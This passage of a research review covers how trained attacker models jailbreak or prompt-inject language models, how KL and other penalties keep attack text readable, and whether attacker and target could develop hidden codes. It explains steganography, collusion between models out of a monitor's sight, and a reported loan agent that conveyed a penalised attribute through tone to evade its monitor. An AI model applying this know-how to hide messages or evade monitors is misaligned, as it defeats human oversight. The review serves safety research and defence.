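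Tava's follow-up includes a better check. It scored the attacks against both the co-trained target and the untrained one, to separate the attacker's progress from changes in the target. This is close to the test with an old copy of the target. If the models had developed a code for obtaining harmful replies, the attacks should have worked better on the co-trained target than on the untrained one.

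In the co-trained run, the late attacks succeeded less often against the target in training (57–65%) than against the untrained one (84%). The two tests used different goals, but the frozen run gives an idea of how much that matters, because its target was the same in both. Its attacks succeeded 51–67% and 67% of the time, a smaller difference. The original target's weaknesses are therefore enough to explain the attacks' success, and co-training mainly made the target harder to fool.

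The co-trained target did not learn to treat the shared opening as a warning. Attacks with the opening succeeded against it 62% of the time, compared with 52% for other attacks. If a code had also developed in the other direction, with the target refusing whenever it saw some mark of the attacker, the opening would have been the obvious mark, since more than four fifths of the late attacks carried it.

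These comparisons are averages from a single run, so a code that appeared in only a few attacks would not show up. Each update of the target took only about 12 small steps, which left it little opportunity to learn new meanings. The four-word opening could also be a trigger made of ordinary words, like "Thursday" in the soup example. Tava warns that the figures do not show that the opening caused the successes. Anyone with access to the attacks could test this by replacing the opening with a paraphrase and checking whether the advantage remains.

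The attackers differ in size, reward and anchoring, which makes it hard to credit any one of these for the readability of the text.

| Study | Attacker and target | Reward | Anchoring | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Gopher against a frozen Gopher chatbot | Offensive reply | KL penalty; question mark required | Fluent questions; 78% contained "invisible" under the weakest penalty |
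| Casper and colleagues, toxic text | GPT-2 Large against frozen GPT-2 XL | Toxic reply, with or without a diversity bonus | No reward for fluency | Broken but partly readable with the bonus; "would" and "you", with no toxic replies, without it |
| Casper and colleagues, false text | GPT-2 Large against frozen GPT-3 | Reply judged false, usually with a diversity bonus | No reward for fluency | Political fragments with the best judge; abuse or nonsense with weaker ones |
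| Liu and colleagues | One Qwen or Llama model in both roles | Harmful reply or wrong refusal | KL penalty; bonus for keeping the request's category | Varied tactics and moderate perplexity |
| Wen and colleagues | RL-Hammer against several targets | Successful prompt injection, with softened scores | No KL penalty | Readable English in a published example |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Qwen against frozen GPT-4.1 or a co-trained Qwen | Harmful reply, plus a score for the prompt | KL penalty; coherence score | A narrow set of framings that also work on other models |
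| Limbach and colleagues | Diffusion model against various frozen targets | Harmful reply | Frozen copy of an often incoherent starting model | From frequent gibberish to mostly coherent prompts |
| Tava, replication | Qwen against co-trained Phi-4-mini | Harmful reply only | Weak KL penalty | Mostly fiction and hypotheticals by automatic label; readability not checked |
| Tava, follow-up | Qwen against frozen or co-trained Phi-4-mini | Harmful reply only | Weak KL penalty | One four-word opening in 62–92% of late attacks |

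## Penalties that keep an attacker's text natural

Most of the attackers that kept writing readable prompts had an anchor, a training term or design that keeps a model's text close to natural language. The most common anchor is the KL penalty. The weight it needs depends on how much better the unreadable prompts work and how improbable they are, and a short derivation gives the exact relation.

### The best attacker under a KL penalty

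Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective for a trained attacker as a reward minus a KL penalty, whose purpose is to avoid gibberish. Let R(*x*) be the average score of the target's replies to the prompt *x*, and let b be the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(*x*) · R(*x*) − b · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

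Now define a particular attacker, π*, by

π*(*x*) = π_ref(*x*) · exp(R(*x*)/b) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(*x*) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = b · log Z − b · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every attacker. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible attacker. It produces each prompt with probability proportional to the prompt's probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(R/b).

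Suppose a readable prompt has a log-probability of −60 under the reference model and an average reward of 0.4, while an unreadable one has a log-probability of −200 and a reward of 0.9. The log of the odds in favour of the unreadable prompt is

(−200 + 60) + (0.9 − 0.4)/b = −140 + 0.5/b.

The best attacker therefore produces the unreadable prompt more often than the readable one only if b is below 0.5/140, or about 0.0036. The switch is abrupt. At b = 0.0038 it produces the readable prompt about 4,500 times as often as the unreadable one, and at b = 0.0034 it produces the unreadable one about 1,200 times as often. If both prompts earned the same reward, the readable one would be more common under any penalty.

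This compares only two prompts, but unreadable strings may come in large families. If the unreadable prompt has 20 tokens and any of 50 tokens would work equally well at each position, there are 50^20 working strings. Their combined log-probability is higher than a single string's by 20 · log 50, about 78, which raises the threshold to 0.5/(140 − 78), about 0.008. A large family of equally good readable prompts would lower the threshold again.

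Normalising the rewards also changes how large the penalty weight must be. If the standard deviation of a group's scores is 0.25, the reward gap of 0.5 becomes 2, and the threshold rises to 2/140, or about 0.014. A weight of 0.01, nearly three times what the raw rewards required, would then be too small. With pass-or-fail scores, the gap between success and failure becomes 2 when half of the attempts succeed and about 4 when one in fifteen does. The penalty therefore has the least effect when successes are rare, which is also when a single lucky prompt most influences what the attacker learns.

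Hong and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, which is below the threshold in the example, and Liu and colleagues used 0.01, which is above it, in their self-play system. The systems scale their rewards differently, so the weights alone don't show which attacker was more likely to drift.

A penalty heavy enough to exclude gibberish can still permit mode collapse, as with the "invisible" questions of Perez and colleagues. If two readable prompts are equally likely under the reference model and earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the best attacker at b = 0.01 writes the first about 22,000 times as often as the second. The formula describes only a perfectly trained attacker. An attacker that never samples the unreadable string during training can stay readable even when the penalty is too light.

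### Scoring the prompt directly

Other anchors score the text of each prompt. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, reward an attacker for text that the target itself would have been likely to write. Their attacker and target take turns continuing a harmless Reddit conversation, and the reward is

α · U(*y*) + ζ · U(*x*, *y*) + γ · log *p*(*x*)/*n*.

U is the probability of unsafe content according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The first term scores the target's reply alone, and the second scores it together with the attacker's text. In the third term, *p*(*x*) is the probability the target assigns to the attacker's text given the conversation so far, and *n* is the length of that text in tokens. This term is γ times the negative log of the perplexity.

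Dividing by the length makes the term easy to compare across prompts, but it also reduces the effect of short unnatural passages. In a 50-token prompt where each token has a log-probability of −3, replacing five tokens with fragments at −10 each lowers the average only to −3.7. The total falls by 35, and a KL penalty would count the full drop. An average therefore penalizes a short trigger inside a long, ordinary paragraph less than a sum does.

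Hardy and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B against a frozen copy of the same model. With γ at 0.25, 39% of the target's replies were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best other method they tried. The attacker's text had a perplexity of about 39, not far above the 21 or so of an untrained model continuing the same conversations.

In the runs that varied γ, attackers trained mainly for success wrote text with higher perplexity. Yet for every method compared, prompts with lower perplexity drew unsafe replies more often. Both results can hold because most very surprising text is probably ineffective. The prompts that work best are somewhat unusual for a Reddit thread because they bring up politics, sex or profanity. An attacker rewarded only for success would move towards those subjects and become less predictable without becoming unreadable.

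Likelihood also differs from fluency. In the same test, prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot had a perplexity of about 72, more than three times that of the untrained model's text. A likelihood term would penalise these human prompts and favour dull or repetitive text that a language model can easily predict.

#### A realism loss for gradient search

Wichers and colleagues tried a similar term with their gradient method. Their realism loss averages −log *p* over the search's candidate tokens at each position, where *p* is the probability a pretrained language model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. This loss is differentiable, so the search can use its gradient along with the gradient backpropagated through the target and the judge.

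The share of distinct prompts that drew an unsafe reply rose from 12% to 44%, and also removing German tokens from the vocabulary raised it to 62%. Coherence improved much less, from an average of 1.73 out of 5 for the basic method to 2.29 for the 62% version, and many of that version's prompts still repeated words or ran them together. The attacker trained with reinforcement learning had a perfect coherence score but succeeded 12% of the time.

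Much of this difference probably comes from the starting points. The realism loss has to move random tokens towards English, while a pretrained attacker already writes English and the penalty only has to keep it doing so. Wichers and colleagues also used their gradients to train a pretrained model to write the prompts, with a penalty for moving its weights away from their original values. This raised coherence further, to 2.89, but only 19% of the prompts succeeded.

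#### Gibberish classifiers and length limits

A developer can also train a classifier to recognise gibberish, or use an existing one. For attacks on chatbots, Hong and colleagues used a public classifier to estimate the probability that the attacker's text was gibberish, and subtracted that probability from the reward. The classifier's examples of gibberish include random keystrokes, unconnected words and sentences with grammatical errors. All of the attackers easily learned to keep the penalty low.

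The classifier's penalty can never exceed 1, whereas a KL penalty keeps growing as the text becomes less probable. But Hong and colleagues gave the KL penalty so little weight that an extra 140 nats of improbability would add only 0.14 to the total penalty. The classifier was therefore the stronger deterrent in their system when it recognised text as gibberish, but it offers no protection against kinds of broken text that it never learned to recognise. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a language model to judge coherence, which should recognise more kinds. Like the classifier, though, it assesses how a prompt reads, not why it works.

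Length limits are simpler still. Drifting models often write long, repetitive messages, so a limit removes the most visible symptom. When Lu and colleagues limited the English messages in the French-to-German translation game to the length of the French sentence, the English score still fell by 6.0 BLEU points, compared with 10.2 without the limit. A short message can still carry a trigger or a code, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token messages.

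### Learning from a student's imitation

*Seeded iterated learning*, proposed by Lu and colleagues, alternates between training for reward and training by imitation, using two copies of each network. Its training objective has no term for natural language.

1. Copy the current sender and receiver, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together for a fixed number of steps to improve the German translation. Their English may begin to drift.
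3. Have the teacher sender translate a set of French sentences, choosing the most likely word each time.
4. Train the student sender to imitate those English messages for a limited number of steps.
5. Train the student receiver to translate the new student sender's messages into German.
6. Start again from the first step with the improved students.

The idea comes from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner with limited practice picks up regular patterns more easily than isolated quirks, so the quirks tend to disappear. The method is called "seeded" because each student starts with the language it already has, whereas students in earlier versions of iterated learning started untrained.

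Lu and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's messages than to the teacher's. The length of each phase also mattered. In a small signalling game, if reward training was too short, imitation kept interrupting the teacher's progress, and if it ran too long, the teacher had already drifted by the time the student imitated it.

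In the translation game, training for reward alone raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the English score. Mixing the reward with a small amount of continued training on human translations gave almost as good a German score but let the English drift. Enough of this training to stop the drift kept the English slightly closer to human text than seeded iterated learning did, but the German score was 0.9 to 3.6 points lower.

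The method made the messages more fluent but no more accurate. Given a message and 20 pictures, a separate model picked the right picture no more often at the end of training than at the start. Even after 60,000 steps, drift returned as soon as Lu and colleagues stopped the imitation phases and kept training for reward, so the repeated imitation had held back the pressure to drift without removing it.

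The procedure doesn't require the two networks to cooperate, so developers could try it on an attacker. It would probably work better against structural drift than against triggers. If the teacher attacker collapsed onto a single meaningless string, that string would be the most regular pattern in its output, and the student would learn it quickly. A consistent shift in meaning, like the one that turned "punk" into a word for a child, could survive for the same reason.

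### Rewards for variety

Developers also want attacks that differ from each other, and rewards for variety pull against most anchors. The full objective of Hong and colleagues for attacks on chatbots is

E[R(*y*) + G(*x*) − b · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · log π(*x*) + λ_B · B_words(*x*) + λ_C · B_meaning(*x*)].

G(*x*) is the gibberish penalty. The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts that the attacker rarely writes. B_words and B_meaning are novelty rewards. B_words falls as the prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts, as measured by BLEU, and B_meaning falls as the prompt's sentence embedding gets closer to those of earlier prompts. Each novelty reward has a weight of 1, the same as the main reward, while the entropy bonus has a weight of 0.01 and the KL penalty 0.001. Hong and colleagues call the method curiosity-driven because it rewards the attacker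 for exploring.

Meaningless text can score well on these terms. Random strings share few word sequences with other text, so they always count as new. With the KL weight at 0.001, an unreadable prompt that is 140 nats less probable than a readable one needs only 0.14 more in novelty to offset the KL penalty, even if it is no better as an attack. Any further pressure toward readable text has to come from the gibberish classifier.

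The entropy bonus also favours large families of strings. With the bonus, the best attacker writes each prompt in proportion to

exp([R(*x*) + b · log π_ref(*x*)] / (b + λ_E)),

leaving aside novelty and the gibberish penalty. Take the family of 50^20 unreadable strings again, with b = 0.01. Without the bonus, the best attacker prefers the single readable prompt to the whole family by about e^12 to 1. With λ_E also at 0.01, it prefers the family by about e^33 to 1. The bonus doesn't change which of two individual prompts is more probable, but it makes the number of alternatives count for more, and there are far more ways to write nonsense than sense.

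Hong and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model, with 137 million parameters, as the attacker. In one task, it received the first four words of a film review and added a few more, and the target continued the text. The novelty rewards made the successful attacks much more varied without reducing the share of toxic replies. Against two models that follow instructions, the rewards also increased the share of toxic replies. One of these targets tended to continue a prompt instead of obeying it, and the attacker sometimes exploited this by sending unfinished sentences. These prompts are in a sense broken text, but a reader can see why they work.

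Hong and colleagues also tested whether a heavier KL penalty alone could provide the variety. It made the prompts more varied, as Perez and colleagues had found, but fewer of them drew toxic replies, and no weight matched the curiosity-driven attacker on both variety and toxic replies. The formula for π* explains this pattern, because as b grows, the best attacker approaches the reference model, which writes varied text but few attacks.

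The same attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies marked as toxic from Llama 2 Chat 7B, a model with extensive safety training. One published example is "What is the most important thing a child can do for a parent?" The target replied that the question made no sense because a child cannot do anything for a parent. A classifier rated this odd but mostly harmless reply 85% likely to be toxic. The anchors kept the question in plain English, which makes it easier to notice that the classifier was probably wrong.

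#### Punctuation that the classifier missed

*GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combined several anchors with several rewards for variety, but the attacker found a behavior that neither the anchors nor the rewards prevented. The attacker was a language model with 1 billion parameters, and its targets were image generators. It learned first from example attacks and then through reinforcement learning.

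The reward is a weighted sum of eight terms:

- the harmfulness of the picture, and a bonus if the prompt and picture both pass the safety filters;
- a bonus for avoiding a list of explicit words;
- three novelty rewards, for the prompt's wording, the prompt's meaning and the picture;
- a gibberish penalty, from the same classifier that Hong and colleagues used;
- a penalty for misusing symbols.

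There was also a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005, and prompts could not exceed 50 tokens.

Wang and colleagues added the symbol penalty because they saw that, after long reinforcement learning, the attacker could begin to overuse punctuation, which made its prompts count as more varied. The gibberish classifier was not good at recognising such text, and the KL penalty and the length limit did not prevent the overuse either.

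The new penalty subtracts 1 if a prompt breaks any of these rules. Prompts must contain at least one word and may contain only letters, digits, spaces and standard English punctuation. They may not have two punctuation marks in a row, or more than 30 punctuation marks per 100 words, not counting commas. Wang and colleagues report that the penalty effectively stopped the misuse.

This is structural drift in a trained attacker, and its cause is unusually clear: the attacker earned the novelty reward just by writing the extra punctuation, whether or not it affected the target. The punctuation was probably not a channel, though developers could check by removing it and testing the prompts again. The repair worked only because the developers could see what had gone wrong and write a rule against it. The rules don't test whether a prompt makes sense, and one of the published prompts describes a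 goddess wearing seven angels on one shoulder.

Other results in the same paper confirm that measures of variety can reward nonsense. MMA-Diffusion, an attack that searches for effective words without regard to fluency, often produced random combinations of words and symbols. In tests on nudity, it scored 0.938 for variety of wording, the highest of any method. Wang and colleagues' attacker scored 0.713, and one trained without novelty rewards scored 0.073. Developers can reduce the pressure for novelty by comparing new prompts with only part of the attacker's history. Wang and colleagues used the latest 1,000 prompts, so that the attacker could return to older strategies that had worked.

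### What anchoring costs

Anchors may also prevent an attacker from finding real weaknesses. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, make this argument about prompt injection, and they remove the pull towards the reference model altogether. They start by splitting the KL divergence into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the entropy of the attacker's output, which is high when its outputs vary widely. H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref(*x*), which is high when the attacker's text is improbable under the reference model. Yin and colleagues keep the entropy term because varied prompts are more likely to include one that works. They drop the cross-entropy term because the reference model contains no information about effective attacks, and an attacker has to move far from it to find them. Hardy and colleagues do roughly the reverse by rewarding likelihood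 but not entropy, although their training method also limits how far the attacker can move.

Without the second part, the entropy bonus dominates training against a strong defence, because nearly every attempt fails and the reward gives the attacker little guidance. The attacker then chooses tokens more and more randomly until its prompts are incoherent and no longer work. Yin and colleagues therefore switch the bonus off whenever the entropy is above a cap of 0.5. If this is in nats per token, it corresponds to choosing between fewer than two equally likely tokens at each step. The cap prevents a slide into random text, but it would not stop an attacker from settling on one particular meaningless string.

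They also give extra weight to rare successes. If one attempt in a group of 15 succeeds, their multiplier raises its weight from about 3.7 to nearly 17. Any odd wording in that prompt gets the same boost, which makes drift more likely. But the attacker starts as a model that writes fluent English, and it is told to write a paragraph that fits smoothly into the surrounding document.

The main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The table gives the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over 13 sets of tasks.

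| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard method, with KL penalty | 5% |
| Extra weight for rare successes, no entropy bonus | 9% |
| Capped entropy bonus, no extra weight | 57% |
| Capped entropy bonus and extra weight | 87% |

These results show that the standard method failed and that the entropy bonus was very important. They don't show how much of the failure was due to the pull towards the reference model, because the methods with the bonus also removed the KL penalty. The second row suggests that the pull was not the main obstacle, since that version also had no KL penalty, according to the full objective, and did hardly any better than the standard method. A clearer test would keep the KL penalty and add the capped bonus.

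There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a light penalty costs much by the end of training. Suppose that each prompt either always works or never does, and that the reference model writes a working one with probability *p*. The odds that the best attacker succeeds are then

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] · exp(1/b).

If *p* is one in a million, the best attacker succeeds about 2% of the time at b = 0.1 but 99.8% at b = 0.05. With b between 0.001 and 0.01, the penalty would hardly reduce its success. A light penalty can still do harm during training. When every attempt in a group fails, the normalised reward is zero, so only the penalty affects the update, and it pulls the attacker back towards its starting point.

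Developers mostly keep an anchor because they want findings they can use. Hardy and colleagues argue that likely prompts are harder to filter out, are more likely to come up in ordinary use and make better training examples. After they trained a GPT-2 model to avoid responses like their attacker's, the average unsafety score of its replies to a separately trained attacker fell from 0.160 to 0.076. They did not compare this with training on less likely attacks, and Wichers and colleagues had also made a model more resistant by training it on incoherent prompts.

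In experiments so far, anchoring has sometimes reduced success and sometimes improved it. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, every sender held close to English did better at the task than the one left to drift.

| Study | Change | Success | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Added rewards for fluency and grounding | Higher | Closer to human English |
| Lu and colleagues | Added rounds of imitation | Slightly higher | English score preserved |
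| Wichers and colleagues | Added a realism loss | Much higher | Slightly more coherent |
| Hardy and colleagues | More weight on likelihood | Lower | Lower perplexity |
| Hong and colleagues | Heavier KL penalty | Lower | More varied |
| Yin and colleagues | Replaced the KL penalty with a capped entropy bonus | Much higher | Not part of the evaluation |

An anchor cannot raise the highest reward that any model could reach, and under Sullivan and Koller's third theorem, loosening the limit on drift always raises that maximum. Anchoring can therefore improve results only by helping training find good text or by preventing the model from exploiting errors in the training reward.

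Both seem to have happened in the experiments where anchoring helped. Searching for messages in English helped Lee and colleagues' sender because the receiver had already learned to read English. The realism loss of Wichers and colleagues narrowed their gradient search in a similar way and made it less dependent on the training judge's mistakes. With the basic method, that judge marked 71% of the prompts as successful, but a larger classifier agreed on only 33%. With the realism loss, the figures were 94% and 86%.

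A KL penalty that keeps the attacker close to its reference model should reduce its success rate more when natural text seldom works against the target. Developers had trained Meta-SecAlign-8B to resist the kind of injection that a language model would write without further training, so the reference model was a poor guide to its weaknesses. Whatever the target, a heavy penalty keeps the attacker's success rate barely above the reference model's. Against a weakly defended chatbot that rate may already be high, and a developer can then set the penalty well above the level needed to keep text readable and lose very little success.

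## Fluent text that carries a hidden meaning

The features that make a prompt look natural can differ from those that make it work, so a penalty on visible oddity might leave an attacker's English fluent while whatever influences the target shifts into details a reader would overlook. Lee and colleagues imagined an extreme case, in which "democracy is a political system" means two elephants and a lion to a trained partner. Hiding messages in innocent-looking material is called steganography. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* that it conceals the existence of a message, whereas cryptography conceals the content.

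### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons published the standard illustration in 1984. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. The warden, Eve, reads everything they write to each other, and she will cut them off and punish them if she notices anything suspicious. They therefore have to hide their plans in messages about harmless things.

In the notation of Yan and colleagues, Alice computes

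*s* = Embed(*K*, *m*, *H*),

where *m* is the secret message, *H* is the conversation so far and *s* is the text that Eve sees. Bob recovers the message with

*m* = Extract(*K*, *s*, *H*).

Both calculations use *K*, a key that Alice and Bob share and Eve lacks. Between language models, the key could be a convention about wording.

The attacker corresponds to Alice, the target to Bob and the monitor to Eve, but the analogy is loose. Bob wants to escape as much as Alice does, whereas a target is usually rewarded for resisting the attacker. An attacker and a target would also have to develop a key during training, which Alice and Bob already have. And unlike Eve, the developers can copy the target, change one word of a prompt and run it again as often as they like.

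### Why fluent text has room for a code

Suppose a prompt has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, such as "big" or "large". That makes 2^10, or 1,024, versions of the prompt that read equally well. If each version had a different meaning to the attacker and target, the choice of version could carry 10 bits.

These ten choices between two synonyms could carry at most ten bits. If people normally use one synonym nine times out of ten, and the attacker has to match that ratio to look ordinary, each choice carries at most 0.47 bits, for a total of 4.7. But a useful code can be very small. If the attacker can choose freely, four choices are enough to distinguish ten goals, and one is enough to distinguish "soup" from "no soup".

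Swapping one synonym for an equally likely one leaves perplexity unchanged. According to Yan and colleagues, people who design hiding methods count low perplexity as a sign of success. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) proves that a model can hide large amounts of data while its perplexity and KL divergence stay well within the range that normal fine-tuning produces. Some published methods even leave the text's probabilities exactly unchanged, so that an eavesdropper could learn nothing from any number of messages. These methods need a secret key and precise calculations with the model's probabilities, so they are a poor guide to what an attacker model would find by chance while being trained for reward.

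A KL penalty heavy enough to rule out gibberish can still penalize a short code made of synonyms only slightly. If the reference model uses each of two synonyms half the time, whatever the goal, an attacker that always picks a particular one for a given goal diverges from the reference model by log 2, or 0.69 nats, per choice. A ten-bit code therefore adds 6.9 nats, not much more than the 4.9 nats for the collapse onto questions containing "invisible". With a penalty weight of 0.01, the code lowers the reward by 0.07. If the code raised the attacker's success by 0.5, the weight would have to exceed 0.07 before using the code reduced the total reward. For a one-bit code with the same benefit, the weight would have to exceed 0.7.

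### What a code would need

Room for a code does not mean that training will produce one. A code between attacker and target would need four things:

- an attacker that can vary its wording to suit a message and stay fluent;
- a target that responds to the variation;
- training that rewards both of them for using the code, or at least does not teach the target to ignore it;
- some pressure against saying the same thing openly.

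Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) show in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* how an incentive to cooperate secretly could arise without any intent to deceive. They split each agent's objective into a main goal *g* and a term *h* for following the rules. If open and secret cooperation improve *g* equally, but only open cooperation lowers *h*, then secret cooperation scores highest. For example, if acting alone scores 0.4, cooperating adds 0.3 and doing so openly subtracts 0.5, then open cooperation scores 0.2 and secret cooperation scores 0.7. The calculation assumes that cooperation helps both agents and that they can cooperate secretly.

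Three kinds of training pipeline meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Requirement | Frozen target | Co-trained target | Monitor's verdict in the attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can encode | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Target can decode | Only through sensitivities it already has | It could learn to | Depends on whether the target learns |
| Training rewards both | No, only the attacker learns | Mostly not, because their rewards are opposed | The verdict doesn't change the target's reward |
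| Pressure against open signals | None from the basic reward | None from the basic reward | Yes, if the monitor penalises visible intent |

A target with frozen weights cannot learn a new code through training, but it may already respond to connotations, such as a worried or confident tone. An attacker can exploit these, though a monitor with a capable outside model can usually detect them too. The target can also still learn within a long conversation. If it kept a record of earlier exchanges and how well they had gone, it could learn new meanings for a phrase. It has no such record if every attack starts a new conversation.

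When the target is trained alongside the attacker, the main obstacle to a hidden code is that the two models have opposing goals. The target could learn what a code word like "umbrella" stands for, but its reward would teach it to refuse requests that use the code.

A monitor's effect on the attacker depends on what the monitor penalises. A gibberish classifier penalises odd text but not plain requests, so it creates no reason to hide a request. The second judge of Bullwinkel and colleagues even rewards prompts for being faithful to the goal, which favours openness. By contrast, the image-generator attacker of Wang and colleagues earned bonuses for passing safety filters and avoiding explicit words. Such a reward discourages open requests. The easiest response is probably a euphemism that the target already understands, since this needs no cooperation from the target.

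### Ability when instructed

In many experiments, researchers tell the models to hide a message and explain how to do it. These experiments measure the models' ability to hide messages but don't test whether they would do it unprompted.

Copies of GPT-4 could not reliably agree on a method for hiding messages without communicating. When Motwani and colleagues tested this, the copies matched about 56% of the time for simple methods and 16% for complex ones. The researchers concluded that the models of the time were not capable of advanced steganography but were improving quickly. In early 2026, Anwar and colleagues still called the steganographic abilities of language models "nascent".

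More recent tests measure sending and reading separately. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,200 texts from three lightweight models that had instructions for hiding a short message. In 168 cases, a program could reconstruct the message from the text although the model reading it had failed. When all three models read the same 158 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Much of the difficulty lay in finding the relevant features of the text. On another set of 72 texts, explaining how to extract those features raised Claude's score from 5 to 57, but GPT-5.4-mini's only from 16 to 30.

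A model can also read less accurately than its correct answers suggest. Tailor and colleagues made 58 edits that each changed one character of a hidden message. Gemini still returned the original message 44 times and gave the edited one only four times. It may have been filling in a likely word from partial evidence, much as people read past a misprint. If so, a code would be less precise for a target model but still usable.

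### Codes that nobody supplied

The clearest case of a code arising in ordinary reinforcement learning is in *MONA* (2025). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, who believed it was the first such case, trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to summarise loan applications and then accept or reject each applicant from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while their finances predicted it 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned +1 and the other earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A frozen model penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

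The agent eventually earned more than 0.4 with almost no penalty. Its performance fell sharply when Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality in an application, so its decisions depended on nationality. The summaries conveyed this information through their tone.

To find out whether this was a private code, they gave the same summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini and calculated

(agent's reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's reward.

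The ratio was low at first, so the agent was mostly using a tone that any similar model would respond to. It later rose to roughly a half, as the agent's own decisions improved and the frozen model's got worse. The ratio alone can't establish a code, because it was about as high for agents trained with MONA, a method that does not reward a summary for the decision that follows. Those agents wrote neutral summaries and became better at deciding. The evidence for a code is that the summaries became less useful to the frozen model as they became more useful to the agent. Anwar and colleagues repeated the task with a smaller model and saw only the earlier stage.

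Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty in this experiment, so the agent earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still conveyed nationality through tone instead of mentioning it. They suggest that the model already avoided the subject before training and so rarely tried mentioning it. This complicates the list of requirements, because pressure against open signals can come from a model's existing habits as well as from a monitor. An attacker built from a model with extensive safety training might behave similarly if the model seldom makes harmful requests outright.

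Language models can also form a convention without any change to their weights. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a sender knew which of four network connections was malicious but was told to keep this confidential. It wrote a summary of a public report, and a receiver then chose a connection to block. After each round, both learned whether the choice was right. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the receiver's accuracy rose from about 25%, which is chance, to 98.8% after 60 rounds. A receiver given the same final messages but no record of earlier rounds scored 26.2%, so the messages' meaning depended on shared experience. A monitor that read the messages one at a time did not prevent this.

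With the same receiver, accuracy was almost as high when GPT-5.6 Terra was the sender (96.2%), but only 36.9% with Claude Opus 5 and 21.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most current models could presumably hide two bits in a paragraph if told how, so the differences more likely reflect how well they work out a convention from sparse feedback.

In both experiments, the writer and reader benefited from understanding each other, and the loan agent was a single model reading its own text. The results are strong evidence that language models can develop codes, but neither experiment tested what happens when the reader loses reward each time the code works.

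### A reward cannot tell one code from another

For reasons unrelated to attacks, Anthropic has jointly trained two language models, one of which passes English text to the other. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the first model describes a third model's internal state in words, and the second reconstructs that state from the description. The researchers hope people can read the descriptions to learn what the third model is doing.

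Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the training score cannot guarantee this. Let *z* be a description, *r* a consistent relabelling that swaps texts for other texts, and *f* the reader. If the writer sends *r*(*z*) and the reader first undoes the relabelling, the result is

*f*(*r*⁻¹(*r*(*z*))) = *f*(*z*).

Relabelling the words leaves the score the same, although every description now means something else to a person. Likewise, if an attacker and a co-trained target both swapped the roles of "Thursday" and "Wednesday", the replies and rewards would not change. A fluency penalty rules out relabellings that turn English into gibberish, but has no effect on those that turn one fluent sentence into another.

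Denamganaï compared each jointly trained reader with one that had never trained with the writer. For a pair based on Qwen, the two readers did equally well. For a pair based on Gemma, the jointly trained reader did better in some tests, which indicates a partly private convention. Monitoring models struggled to tell true accounts from close but false ones when they read either writer's descriptions. Private conventions did not explain this; most of the information the monitors lacked was not in the text.

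Developers can look for a code by comparing how strongly a partner and an outsider react to a change in wording. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) measures how much a paraphrase changes each reader's actions, then subtracts the outsider's change from the partner's. Suppose a co-trained chatbot (the partner) recommends soup for 90% of the original prompts and 20% of the paraphrases, while its old copy (the outsider) recommends it for 25% and 20%. The gap is 0.70 minus 0.05, or 0.65. In simulated markets where some pairs of sellers had received a code, the gap was between 0.48 and 0.59 with the code and close to zero without it. Like other paraphrase tests, the measure can't detect codes that depend on what a message says.

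### Why an attacker may not bother

Plain persuasion already works well on many targets. Most first attempts by Tava's trained attackers succeeded, usually with fictional or hypothetical framings. If ordinary prompts succeed 80% of the time, even a perfect hidden code could add only 20 percentage points. A new code is also useless at first, because the attacker's choice of synonym has no special meaning to the target. Persuasion is rewarded from the first update, so training reinforces it early.

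This reply is weaker when the target resists nearly every readable attack, or when a monitor penalises any prompt whose purpose is plain. The attacker would then have much more to gain from a code, but the target would not, because training it to refuse a plain request also gives it an incentive to refuse the same request in code. A resistant target is therefore more likely to push an attacker towards triggers and connotations than towards a shared language. The case for expecting a code is strongest when both models can get more reward by understanding each other, which developers can check by looking at the two rewards before training.

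A co-trained target gains from a cue that helps it recognise its training attacker, even if plain requests would have worked well, so persuasion is also no substitute for such a cue.
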